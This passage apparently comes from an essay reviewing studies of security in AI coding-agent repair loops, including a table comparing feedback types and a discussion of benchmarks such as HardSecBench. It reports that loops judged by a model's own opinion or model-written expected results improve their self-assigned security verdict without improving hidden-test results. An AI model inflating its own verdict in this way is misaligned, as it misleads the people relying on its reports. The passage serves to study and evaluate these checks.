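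Chen and colleagues compared these checks on GPT-5-Nano, with Claude Opus 4.5 reviewing the code for weaknesses that scanners miss. Such weaknesses increased in 12.5% of chains with no protection, 20.8% when only a scanner could reject changes, and 2.1% with the full framework. They conclude that a scanner alone makes security worse. If each figure covers 96 chains, that is 20 chains against 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop to two chains is more convincing, although the reviewer was looking for missing defences and the framework is designed to keep defences in place. The protected loop also completed only 77% of the requested changes.

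*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of feedback. It tests GPT-5.4-mini in the same five-round repair loop with four kinds of feedback. Each kind came with its own verdict on whether a program was secure, while hidden tests measured whether the program both worked and resisted attack.

| Feedback | Change in its own verdict | Change on the hidden tests |
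|---|---|---|
| Results of attacks run on the program | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| Scanner (CodeQL) | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A language model's opinion of the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attack tests with expected answers written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

For the first kind, GPT-5.4-mini wrote scripts that attacked the program but did not specify expected results. The harness ran them and recorded what happened. Fixed rules were used to judge the clear cases, and GPT-5.4-mini judged the rest. In the last row, the program was also run, but a model supplied the expected results, as in the `slugify` example. Running the code therefore helped only when the model didn't set the expected results in advance. On whole repositories, the attack results raised the share of tasks that passed the security tests by only 3 to 5 points.

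Nearly 40% of the first versions failed the hidden tests, so this experiment doesn't test whether secure programs decay. The loop guided only by a model's opinion is the closest to one without an anchor, and its score on the hidden tests neither rose nor fell.

Anchors also protect only what they check. In *HardSecBench* (2026), which tests code for hardware, feedback about functional failures fixed most of those failures within one or two rounds but rarely fixed security flaws. A coding agent whose only anchor is an ordinary test suite has much the same weakness as the loop that lost its bounds check. The missing check would be caught only if someone outside the loop had written a test with a name that is too long, or if the harness attacked the program and recorded the result.
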